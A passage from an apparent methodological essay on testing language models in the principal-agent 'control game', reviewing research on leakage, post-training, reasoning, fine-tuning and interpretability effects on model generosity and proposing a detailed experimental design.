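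Liang warns that a model could do well on this measure by always giving the most common answer. The ten invented agents from earlier, seven of whom freely give 30 points and three of whom give nothing, show why. A model that always gives 30 scores 0.7, since 70% of people do the same. A randomly chosen person scores only

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The model wins by leaving out the selfish agents.

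Liang also questions whether a language model's success in known experiments carries over to new ones. The predictions of an economic theory all follow from the same assumptions, so its success in one game is some evidence about how it will do in the next. A language model has no comparable set of assumptions that would make its choices in a new game fit its choices in old ones.

### Recalling the published experiment

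Researchers call it leakage when an experiment's text or results are in a model's training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes this from memorization, in which a model reproduces its training text instead of generalizing from it.

The simplest test for leakage is to ask the model whether it recognises the experiment. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, did this to challenge a claim that groups of language models spontaneously develop social conventions. The claim was based on a game in which two players each pick a word from a list, gaining points if their words match and losing points if they don't. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a successful round and how the group would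 end up. Most models' answers identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that the whole group would settle on one word.

Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the observed conventions are exactly what we would see if the models were reproducing what they know about such games. That conclusion is sound, but their test doesn't show that the models relied on this knowledge when they played. The researchers asked for an existing theory, which encourages a model to look for one. Also, anyone who has just earned 100 points with a choice can work out from the rules alone that repeating it makes sense.

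*Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models in simulated asset markets, has more specific evidence. When shown the instructions from the human experiment that the study repeated, o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 all correctly named the original paper and its authors. They also described its main findings, such as prices drifting away from the asset's value, though not on every attempt. But no model correctly stated how high the price bubbles had risen. The correct figure was near 1,000, and the models' guesses were mostly between 100 and 300.

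The researchers also searched the explanations that models wrote while forecasting prices. Those from o3 contained the name "Hommes" and phrases such as "previous experiments" and "learning-to-forecast". So o3 at least sometimes connected the task to published research while making its decisions. Barrie and Törnberg could not establish this from their questions.

If models recall the control game in the same way, they may reproduce the finding that control lowers transfers without reproducing the size of the effect. Lower transfers under control would then be weak evidence that a model had reacted to distrust, and a drop that differed in size from the published one would not rule out recall.

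Yan and colleagues' measurements of trust have this problem. GPT-4.1's expectations about repayment came closest to the results of a meta-analysis of human trust games, but Yan and colleagues had prompted the model to imagine being a behavioral economics researcher. Such a researcher would know that literature, so GPT-4.1 may have drawn on published averages rather than on what it had learned from ordinary writing about trust.

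Researchers can try to prevent recall by disguising the experiment. Horton and colleagues did this with a well-known survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They had GPT-4 rate the fairness of the increase under personas ranging from socialist to libertarian. They then translated the question into ten languages, invented ten new stories, such as a bakery raising its bread prices before a holiday, and had GPT-4 write ten more that were meant to change the answers. Personas further to the right still generally rated the increases as fairer, although in the translated versions the liberal personas rated them as slightly fairer than the moderate ones.

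The result evidently doesn't depend on the snow shovels. But a model could pass this test because the claim that socialists dislike price increases appears many times in its training data, even if it can't predict how real socialists would answer. The stories designed to change the answers may also have been too easy, since GPT-4 both wrote them and responded to them.

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that relabelling a game disguises it, because a model can recognize the structure under the new labels. They would prefer a completely new game, but then researchers would also need new human data for comparison. Researchers could instead use existing experiments that appeared after the model's training data ended. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4's survey predictions this way, and the predictions passed. For games, the nearest equivalent is to change the rules, and GPT-4 did worse on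 that test. When Gao and colleagues changed the bonus in their number-choosing game, GPT-4 kept its answers, as one would expect if it was recalling them or reacting to surface cues.

People can also know too much about an experiment. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to play as theory predicts. An experimenter can exclude such students from the sample, but cannot remove the economics literature from a finished model.

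### Before and after post-training

Many developers release both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the assistant they made from it. If the assistant is more generous than the base model, post-training is the likely cause. In the closest large comparison, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

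Shapira and colleagues had the models predict people's choices rather than play the games. They showed each model the rules and everything that had happened so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each of the person's options. They correlated these probabilities with what people did, and compared the correlations within each pair of base and post-trained models. Excluding comparisons in which the method didn't work properly, the base model had the higher correlation 213 times and the post-trained model 22 times. Base models still won about five times as often when both models received identical prompts, so the prompt format does not explain the result.

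The pattern reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models in one-shot games with two options per player, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. They also predicted better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls a model's predictions toward how people ought to behave. That is a reasonable guide to what people do in one-shot games, but over several rounds people bluff, hold grudges and return favours, which base models predict better.

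This supports two of the explanations. Base models seem to have learned a good deal about reciprocity and retaliation from text alone, and post-training seems to hide or distort some of it. But a model may correctly predict that a person will retaliate and still not retaliate when it plays the game itself. The count of wins is also a poor measure of how much better the winner was. The comparison includes no trust game, so it can't show whether post-training makes a trustee more generous.

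It is hard to say which of the two patterns the control game should follow. The game lasts only one round, which favours the post-trained model. But the agent responds to something the principal has just done, and people typically respond in a way that standard theory does not predict.

Liang attributes the extra altruism of language models to post-training that encourages helpfulness. The size of the excess makes this plausible. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) ran a simple trust game on GPT-4o. As trustee, the model repaid the trustor 95% of the time, compared with 33% for people. A model that only imitated typical human choices would not repay almost three times as often. However, the excess could also come from human-written text, because people describe and recommend more generosity than they practise. Only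 a test of GPT-4o's base model could separate the two explanations, and outside researchers have no access to it.

Post-training does not always make a model generous. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. Their cooperation was close to zero in nearly every role. These models are also assistants, so whatever made GPT-4o generous is not common to all assistants.

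### Reasoning before the answer

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a four-player public goods game to test whether reasoning itself reduces cooperation. Each point contributed returned half a point to the contributor. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 runs when it answered directly. Cooperation fell by about 60% when it first reasoned through five or six steps, and with 15 steps the cooperation rate was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect.

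These runs all used the same model, so neither its training data nor its post-training can explain the difference. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and the last step in the sequence Li and Shirado describe was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The extra steps therefore gave the model a goal as well as more reasoning to do.

They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from four developers. The table shows how many times out of 100 each cooperated.

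| Without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in every row, but the drop ranged from 3 to 98 runs. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses the same model with and without extended thinking, and its drop was small. o1 was trained differently from GPT-4o, so its lower cooperation may come from that training rather than from reasoning before each answer. DeepSeek-V3 already cooperated very little in the prisoner's dilemma, so its cooperation there could not fall much.

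Li and Shirado compare the result to a study by Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided quickly contributed more than people who took their time. Other researchers dispute how to interpret that study. Even if the study is right, the resemblance doesn't show that models inherited the tendency from human behaviour. They could have learned both answers from human writing without picking up the way people think. Human writing contains praise for people who contribute, and it also contains economics textbooks that prove a player earns more by not contributing. A model that answers at once may follow the praise, and a model that reasons first may reach the textbooks' conclusion.

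### Changing what the model has read

Researchers can test the influence of text more directly by giving a model new text to learn from. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) produced four large sets of invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks in the same formats and differed only in the users' main motive, which was to help others, to exploit others, to pursue their own legitimate goals, or just to finish a task. For instance, a document about literature reviews might describe researchers making findings accessible to the public, or researchers leaving out contrary evidence to mislead funders.

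Each set contained more than 12,000 training documents. Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on them and had the copies play the trustor in a trust game with $10. In some versions they showed the model ten earlier exchanges, in which the other side had repaid either generously or very little. They also replaced the other player's decision with a random device that had the same record. Any money the device did not return still went to the other player. These are the average amounts the models sent:

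| Who decides on repayment, and the record | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| A person who repaid generously | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| An AI-assistant user who repaid generously | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A device that repaid generously | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person who repaid little | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| A device that repaid little | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The documents about exploitative users made the model less trusting of people, and it trusted the kind of people it had read about least. It was not stingy in general, since it sent the devices at least as much as the other copy did.

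The device plays a similar role to the minimum set by the rules in the control game, because its record is the same as the person's but no person is responsible for it. The copy trained on helpful users sent similar amounts to a person who had repaid little ($4.3) and to a device with the same record ($5.4). The copy trained on exploitative users sent $0.1 to the person and $7.2 to the device. So text about people's motives can change how much a model's behaviour depends on who made a decision. Control aversion in people also depends on who made the decision.

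Some of the results are hard to explain. One copy sent $7.2 to a device that had repaid little ten times, although this was a bad investment. The model may have attributed poor repayment to bad luck in a device and to bad character in a person. Both copies sent nothing to a person who had repaid little in three exchanges, but the copy trained on helpful users sent $4.3 after ten such exchanges. With a generous AI-assistant user, both copies predicted that they would get about $15 back if they sent everything, but they sent very different amounts.

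Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. When it had no record of a stranger, it sent them $2.3 before the training, $3.4 after training on text about helpful users, and $1.1 after training on text about exploitative ones. The copy trained on exploitative users also sent more to a bad device ($3.5) than to a bad person ($1.5). But the copy trained on helpful users sent the bad device even more, $6.5, so the reversal in the last row of the table appeared only in Qwen.

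The researchers also tested other explanations for the shift in Qwen's stated beliefs about users. The shift occurred even when the documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text. It remained when the documents no longer described how the assistants behaved, and training on texts about misaligned AI produced a different pattern. The descriptions of users therefore seem to have caused the shift. However, another language model wrote these documents, and they repeated one message thousands of times to a model that had already finished its normal training. The human writing in ordinary training data is far more mixed, so the experiment can't show how much of Qwen's original trust came from that writing.

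Lu and colleagues changed the trustee's behaviour as well, by training GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of a sequential prisoner's dilemma. One version learned from solutions that maximize a player's own expected points. The other learned from a moral rule that maximizes

½ × (own expected points) + ½ × (own expected points if the other player used the same strategy).

Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 65 points, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 80 while the cooperator gets 20. A selfish second mover answers cooperation with defection and gains 15 points. A player following the moral rule also considers what would happen if both players used this strategy. The first mover would cooperate, the second would defect, and a player with an equal chance of either role would average 50 points instead of 65. The player gains the 15 points only when moving second after the first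 mover cooperates. Under the probabilities Lu and colleagues assumed, that happens about 17% of the time, so the gain averages 2.5 points and the moral player cooperates.

After training, the selfish version never cooperated as second mover in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game is a more informative test because it was not in the training examples. In that game, the trustee could either keep all the gains or return enough to leave both players with equal amounts. The table shows how often the trustee returned money.

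| Trustee's points from keeping or returning | People | GPT-4o before training | After selfish training | After moral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or 50 | 27% | 86% | 40% | 30% |
| 90 or 50 | 18% | 88% | 82% | 100% |
| 80 or 60 | 35% | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| 90 or 60 | 25% | 98% | 66% | 100% |
| 80 or 70 | 51% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| 90 or 70 | 40% | 98% | 82% | 100% |
| Average | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |

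Selfish training reduced repayment from 95% to 55%, although a selfish trustee should never repay. The selfishly trained model also repaid more often when keeping the money was worth 90 points than when it was worth 80, while people did the opposite. Keeping 90 left the trustor with 10 points instead of 20, so the model may still have been avoiding the more unequal outcome. It had learned the right answer to the game in its training examples but not a general preference for its own payoff.

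The selfish version also picked up a habit that was bad for its payoff. It cooperated every time it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even in a game where its own stated expectations implied an average of 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model copied this from the training examples, where they had deliberately included many cases in which cooperating first was the best choice. The model had apparently learned the usual answer rather than the calculation behind it.

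A robustness check in the same study supports the idea that surface cues affect behaviour. GPT-4o answered defection with cooperation in only 2% of cases when given instructions that Lu and colleagues had adapted for language models, but it kept cooperating after a defection when given the exact instructions from the human experiment. A researcher could therefore conclude that the model punishes unkindness or that it tolerates it, depending on the instructions used.

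Both training studies show that data can shape how a model trusts and repays, but not that ordinary human text produced the original behaviour, because training can change a behaviour that had a different cause. Lu and colleagues could presumably have made GPT-4o less generous with the same 400 examples whether its generosity came from novels, economics papers or post-training.

### Looking inside the model

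Another approach is to find the part of the model that produces generous choices. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the dictator game. The model gave 46.4% with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into many individual signals called features, and picked out the 2,048 features whose activity differed most between the generous and selfish prompts.

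They then kept the generous prompt but set some of these features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that were relatively active in tasks with several reasoning steps lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing the same number of other features, chosen at random, lowered it by only 0.6 points. The difference in giving between the two prompts was 27 points, so the 328 features accounted for more than a third of it.

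Next, Zhang and colleagues used the difference between generous and selfish activity to steer the model, much as Cook and colleagues had done. As a trustor in the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. Steering it towards generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering it towards selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. The same steering barely affected its answers to three maths puzzles, so the steering did not simply make all the model's numbers larger or smaller.

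These interventions show that the features help cause the model's choices, which comparing prompts and answers could not establish, but they don't show where the features came from. The model could have formed them while training on human text or during post-training, and the researchers examined only the post-trained version. The researchers also found the features by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so the features may mainly serve to carry out such instructions and have less effect when the prompt contains none.

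Without any intervention, Llama gave away 46.4% of its money when it could get nothing back, but only 16.4% when the other player could repay it. This is a further reason to doubt that it has a single altruistic disposition. Xie and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 both sent more when repayment was possible. Something in the description of the trust game, perhaps the idea of investing, seems to have made Llama send less.

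To find out where a behaviour originally came from, researchers would have to change a model's pretraining data. Training a large model separately for each test would be very expensive, but *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run by altering 1.8% of the text. One experiment added documents about fictional entities to see what the model would learn about them, and another added the answers to benchmark questions. None of the experiments involved games.

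A similar experiment could remove every paper and summary about the control game from the training text. If the resulting base model still gave less when controlled, recall of the published result could not explain it. If the effect appeared only after post-training, the assistant character would be the more likely source. Learned reciprocity would be much harder to test this way. People write about resenting distrust in novels, advice columns and complaints about their managers, and removing all such text would leave little for a model to learn language from.

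## How the control game could be run on language models

To run Falk and Kosfeld's game on a language model, a researcher needs a prompt with the rules, a program that rejects transfers below the minimum, and several thousand short conversations. Interpreting the results is harder, because a model could transfer less under a minimum for reasons unrelated to distrust. The design proposed here combines controls from the human experiments with precautions against known faults in experiments on models.

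### The conditions

The model plays the agent with the original payoffs and a minimum of 5, 10 or 20. The prompt contains no persona and no goal, because a model told to maximize profit may transfer nothing even when free. In the reference condition, the principal has no power to restrict the agent and the prompt mentions no minimum. The other conditions each change something:

- The principal could impose the minimum but leaves the agent free.
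- The principal imposes the minimum.
- The experimenter imposes it as a rule of the game.
- A random device decides whether the minimum applies.
- The number appears in the prompt but limits nothing, as in "this is session 5".
- The principal cannot restrict the agent but writes "I don't trust you".
- The principal imposes the minimum and gives a benign reason, such as "I do this with everyone, so that a typing error can't leave me with nothing".

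The first condition in the list is easy to get wrong. In the human game, free agents know which minimum the principal could have imposed, so both groups see the number. A researcher who offers free agents "0 to 120" and controlled agents "5 to 120" shows the 5 only to the controlled group. If the model is prone to anchoring, seeing the 5 could by itself lower that group's transfers, which would look like control aversion.

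The random device also has to leave some agents free, because free agents in an experiment with people responded to who had left them free. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control* (Burdin, Halliday and Landini, 2018), either the principal or a neutral third party decided whether to impose a minimum of 10. The third party received a flat $5 regardless of the transfer. Controlled agents gave similar amounts whoever had imposed the minimum, but free agents gave more when the principal had chosen to leave them free than when the third party had. Burdin and colleagues conclude that agents reward trust more than they punish distrust.

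When a random device decides whether to impose the minimum, the agent could have been left free, which was impossible in the treatment where Falk and Kosfeld fixed the minimum in the rules. A random device is also better than a third party for testing a model, since an obedient model might try to please the third party.

With both outcomes of the device, a researcher can split the difference between free and controlled transfers into three parts. Let P be the transfer when the principal decides and D the transfer when the device decides:

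P(free) − P(controlled) = [P(free) − D(free)] + [D(free) − D(controlled)] + [D(controlled) − P(controlled)].

The first bracket is the reward for being trusted, the second is the effect of the restriction itself, and the third is the punishment for distrust. Suppose a model transfers 25 points when the principal leaves it free and 24 when she restricts it. When the device makes the choice, the model transfers 18 points if left free and 24 if restricted. The total difference is only 1 point because a 6-point increase from the restriction offsets most of the 7-point reward for trust, and there is no punishment for distrust. The total alone would look like indifference to control.

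### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected change in transfer for a model that transfers about 40 points in the reference condition. "Obedience" here means treating a binding minimum as the amount the principal wants, rather than only as a limit.

| Condition | Distrust | Anchoring | Obedience | Recall of the published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal could restrict but doesn't | Same or higher | Toward the number | Same | Same |
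| Principal sets the minimum | Lower | Toward the number | Down to the minimum | Lower |
| Experimenter sets it | Same | Toward the number | Down to the minimum | Smaller drop |
| Random device sets it | Same | Toward the number | Down to the minimum | Unclear |
| Number does not bind | Same | Toward the number | Same | Same |
| Distrust without restriction | Lower | Same | Same | Unclear |
| Restriction with a benign reason | Smaller drop | Toward the number | Down to the minimum | Lower |

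All four explanations predict that the model will give less when the principal sets the minimum, so the basic game cannot be used to distinguish between them. A larger drop under the principal's minimum than under the experimenter's would be evidence that anchoring and obedience are not the whole explanation. A drop after the message "I don't trust you", with no number and no restriction, would be the most direct evidence that the model is reacting to distrust. The message should not mention how much the principal expects, because a model could take "I don't expect much from you" as permission to give little.

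Distrust and recall predict the same result in several rows, and the risk of recall is considerable. A model may have been trained on both the article and the data from the original experiment, which have been public since 2019 as Falk and Kosfeld's *Replication data for: The Hidden Costs of Control*. The researcher should therefore also run the main conditions with minimums that Falk and Kosfeld never used, and with each point worth three to the principal, which moves the equal split from 40 to 30.

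Real results will probably combine several effects. If transfers fell by 20 points when the principal set the minimum, by 12 when the experimenter set it, and by 5 when the number was not binding, a reasonable first reading would be that 5 points came from anchoring, 7 from the restriction itself, and 8 from the principal's decision. This assumes the effects are additive, which they may not be.

Anchoring should be measured separately in each model because its strength varies. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that numbers in the prompt mostly shifted the answer probabilities of six open models toward those numbers, but by very different amounts. According to research summarized in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), anchors sway models that are unsure of an answer but not models that are confident in it, whether or not the answer is right. A transfer has no right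 answer, so a model that is unsure which of many amounts to choose may be especially easy to anchor.

A useful measure comes from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026):

anchoring index = [ln(answer with high number) − ln(answer with low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)].

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the answers grew in proportion to it. If the model transfers 30 points on average in "session 5" and 36 in "session 20", the index is ln(36/30) / ln(20/5), or about 0.13. The study computes the index separately for irrelevant and informative numbers, and subtracts the first from the second. In the control game, an informative number could be a suggestion from the principal that the agent is free to ignore. If transfers were 10 after a suggestion of 5 and 30 after a suggestion of 20, the index would be about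 0.79. The difference of 0.66 would show that the model mainly responds to what the principal seems to want, rather than to any number in the text. The index can be computed only if average transfers are above zero, because zero has no logarithm.

The design has 23 versions of the game, with three minimums, two outcomes for the device and one reference condition. Twenty wordings of each version, with 50 answers per wording, would come to 23,000 conversations per model. This is feasible because each reply needs only one number.

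### One conversation or two

Most of Falk and Kosfeld's subjects stated both what they would transfer if left free and what they would transfer if controlled. Asking a model for both in one conversation makes the purpose of the experiment fairly obvious, and a model trained on text about the hidden cost of control may give a lower transfer under control because that is the expected result.

The other problem is that the model sees its first answer when it produces the second. It may repeat the number for consistency or change it for contrast. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the confidence that models expressed over five turns of a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident, mostly on open-ended questions, where its average fell from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The study measured stated confidence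 rather than transfers, but it suggests that earlier answers affect some models and not others, so a researcher can't correct every model by the same amount.

In experiments on people, the danger seems smaller. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons systems that asked the same respondents repeated questions, cites two reassuring results. Mummolo and Peterson varied how much they told survey subjects about what the researchers hoped to find, and it made little difference to the treatment effects. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that asking each person under several conditions gave similar results to using separate groups and was much more precise. Assuming the same of models would be risky, because they often react more strongly than people to small hints and can sometimes name the published experiment from its instructions.

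Separate conversations avoid both problems. They also follow a rule from human laboratories that Wang and colleagues recommend for models, which is to prevent subjects from communicating, so that they can't work out the purpose of the experiment from one another and their answers stay independent. But separate conversations lose the comparison within one subject that identifies control-averse individuals. Suppose half of a model's free runs transfer 40 points and half transfer 20, while half of its controlled runs transfer 20 and half transfer 10. At least two patterns fit:

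| | Runs that would give 40 when free | Runs that would give 20 when free | Share that cut their transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | Give 20 when controlled | Give 10 when controlled | 100% |
| Second pattern | Give 10 when controlled | Give 20 when controlled | 50% |

The mean falls from 30 to 15 in both patterns. More runs would never show which is correct, because nothing links a particular free run to a particular controlled one.

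A researcher could restore part of the connection by copying a conversation. The model would first make some unrelated choices, such as dividing money with a stranger. One copy of the conversation would then continue with a principal who restricts the agent, and another with a principal who does not. Neither copy would contain the other's question or answer, whereas a person who faced both cases would remember the first. The researcher would have to continue each copy many times, since a single pair of answers may differ by chance. Comparing the answers would then show which earlier conversations lead to control aversion. These conversations are only a rough equivalent of individuals, and if the earlier choices hardly vary, there will be few differences to find.

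*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) demonstrates another weakness of separate prompts, using shopping decisions. Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o-mini whether it would buy each of 40 products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. When they raised the price and asked the model to fill in details missing from the prompt, it also gave higher prices for competing products and for its own last purchase. As the price rose, the model's purchases first rose and then fell, whereas people bought less.

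Adding detail to the prompt helped only up to a point. When the prompt fixed the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and otherwise refused, because the added detail had become the main thing they considered. Describing the workplace, the principal's income and the agent's past in a prompt for the control game could likewise make those details the main thing the simulated agent considers.

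When Gui and Toubia told the model that the price had been drawn at random, the average error in the predicted share of buyers fell from 0.53 to 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers, which may explain some of the improvement. The change of role also matters for the control game, because a model that predicts what an agent would transfer is no longer playing the agent.

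The best compromise is probably to explain in every conversation that the principal can either restrict the agent or not, report which the principal chose, and ask for one transfer. The prompts then differ only in the sentence reporting the choice. A smaller version with the strategy method, asking for a transfer under each choice in random order, would show how much the method changes the answers.

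### Predicting people and describing the model

Whether the results have to match human results depends on what the researcher wants to know. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes studies that describe how a model behaves, studies that use it to simulate people, and studies that use it to explain how human thinking works. Only the second and third kinds require the model to resemble people, and the third also requires evidence about the model's internal processes.

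A finding such as "this model transfers 12 points less when the principal imposes a minimum of 5" describes the model, so it can be true and useful however people behave in the same game. For example, it could help a company decide how tightly to restrict its software agents. The finding still has to hold when the prompt is reworded. Lin describes an experiment in which several of the moral preferences that researchers had attributed to GPT models reversed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were changed to "(A)" and "(B)".

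Calling the 12-point drop "control aversion" requires more evidence, since the term implies a reaction to being controlled. Lin argues that a model's plausible answers to a measure developed for people do not show that the measure is valid for the model. The conditions in the table would provide some of the missing evidence. If the drop depends on who imposed the minimum and shrinks when the minimum comes with a benign reason, it plays the same role in the model's behavior as control aversion does in people's, whether or not the model feels anything.

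A model's answers alone cannot establish a claim about people, such as that nurses would work less hard under a minimum quota. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines when simulated answers can support such claims. Researchers often show that a model matches people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. The paper gives the trust games of Xie and colleagues as an example. Hullman and colleagues accept this approach for exploration, such as choosing which designs to test on people, but reject it for confirming a hypothesis, because a match in one setting does not guarantee that the model is unbiased in the next.

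They argue that simulated answers can replace human ones outright only if two conditions hold. The model must not have been trained on the experiments in question or on others in the range the researcher wants to generalize to, and its errors must not distort the quantity being estimated. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because even small errors can distort the estimate if they differ between treatments. Suppose a model overstates people's free transfers by 3 points and understates their controlled transfers by 3. Its average error is zero, but it overstates the effect of control by 6 points, which is more than the entire drop in the original experiment with a minimum of 10.

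To check the second condition, a researcher would need the human answers that the model was supposed to make unnecessary. Hullman and colleagues therefore favour combining a human sample with a larger simulated one. In the simplest version, the estimate is

human result − λ × (model's result for the same people − model's result for the larger sample),

where λ is a weight that the researcher chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible. Imagine that 200 people reduce their transfers by 7 points under control. The model predicts a reduction of 18 for those 200 people and 17 for 5,000 others drawn from the same population. With λ = 1, the combined estimate is 7 − (18 − 17) = 6 points. The model exaggerates the effect by 11 points, but this error appears in both of its predictions and cancels out. What remains is its information that the 200 people were slightly more control-averse than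 the population.

Adding simulated decisions to human ones has brought only a modest gain so far. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the estimates about as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have. At that rate, a researcher studying how people react to control would learn nearly as much from the human experiment alone. *Large Language Models* (2024), which develops the statistical framework behind the two conditions, recommends using simulated subjects to extend a human sample rather than replace it.

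Several conditions in the proposed design, including distrust without restriction, have no counterpart in the original human experiment. Researchers who want to predict human behavior would have to run these conditions on people as well. For describing the model, a human comparison would be optional but would still help to interpret the results.

Any human comparison group should also play for hypothetical points, as the model does, because people may react differently when their earnings are at stake. Control aversion was more common among 228 people paid a flat fee for playing the control game than among people whose earnings depended on the transfers.

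### From stated points to actual work

Even a carefully controlled game with points leaves out most of what produces the hidden costs of control in practice. The model loses nothing by transferring 40 points instead of 5, and it contributes only one number. An agent that writes software or handles correspondence can reduce its effort in many ways. Su lists some of the choices that make up this effort: which tools to use, how often to retry, how much of its stored memory to consult and whether to ask the user. A principal can rarely specify all of these, so she depends on work she did not request.

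A task version could measure such work directly. For example, the principal asks the agent to repair one reported fault in a small program. The researcher has planted three other faults nearby, which the principal would want to know about but has not mentioned. The agent can make 20 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a test) and must divide them between this job and another. An extra check for the principal leaves fewer calls for the other job, so the agent actually gives something up instead of only being told in the prompt that it does.

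*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) offers a precedent for costs of this kind. Models acting as managers chose between a cheap and an expensive language model and set a limit on how much text it could produce. The managers chose the expensive model more often as the contract's incentive parameter rose, roughly as theory predicts. But the researchers had told them to maximize profit, and a test of voluntary effort would have to leave that instruction out.

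In the controlled version, the principal requires the agent to use at least two calls to test the repair, and the software refuses a submission without them. In the free version, the agent learns that the principal could have required this but chose not to. In other versions, the software's standard rules or a random device would impose the same requirement, or the principal would express distrust without requiring anything. The main outcome is how many of the planted faults the agent reports. If it reports fewer when the principal imposes the requirement than when the standard rules do, the principal's choice to impose it has reduced the agent's voluntary work.

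Counting tool calls or measuring the length of the agent's reasoning would be a poor substitute. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that instructions can change how much an agent searches and checks even when the task and model stay the same, and that additional effort sometimes raises the cost without improving the result. The software that connects the model to its tools also affects how much work the model does, so every condition has to use the same software and settings.

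The two required tests could reduce unrequested work for more mundane reasons. They use up calls, and they may draw the agent's attention to the repair and away from the surrounding code. Both effects would be the same under the standard rules, so comparing control with the standard rules is more informative than comparing it with freedom. In every condition, the model may also make little effort because its developers trained it to do only what the user asked. Every prompt should therefore include a statement that the principal welcomes reports of other problems. This makes the extra work slightly less voluntary, but without it, a model that reports nothing could just be staying within its instructions.
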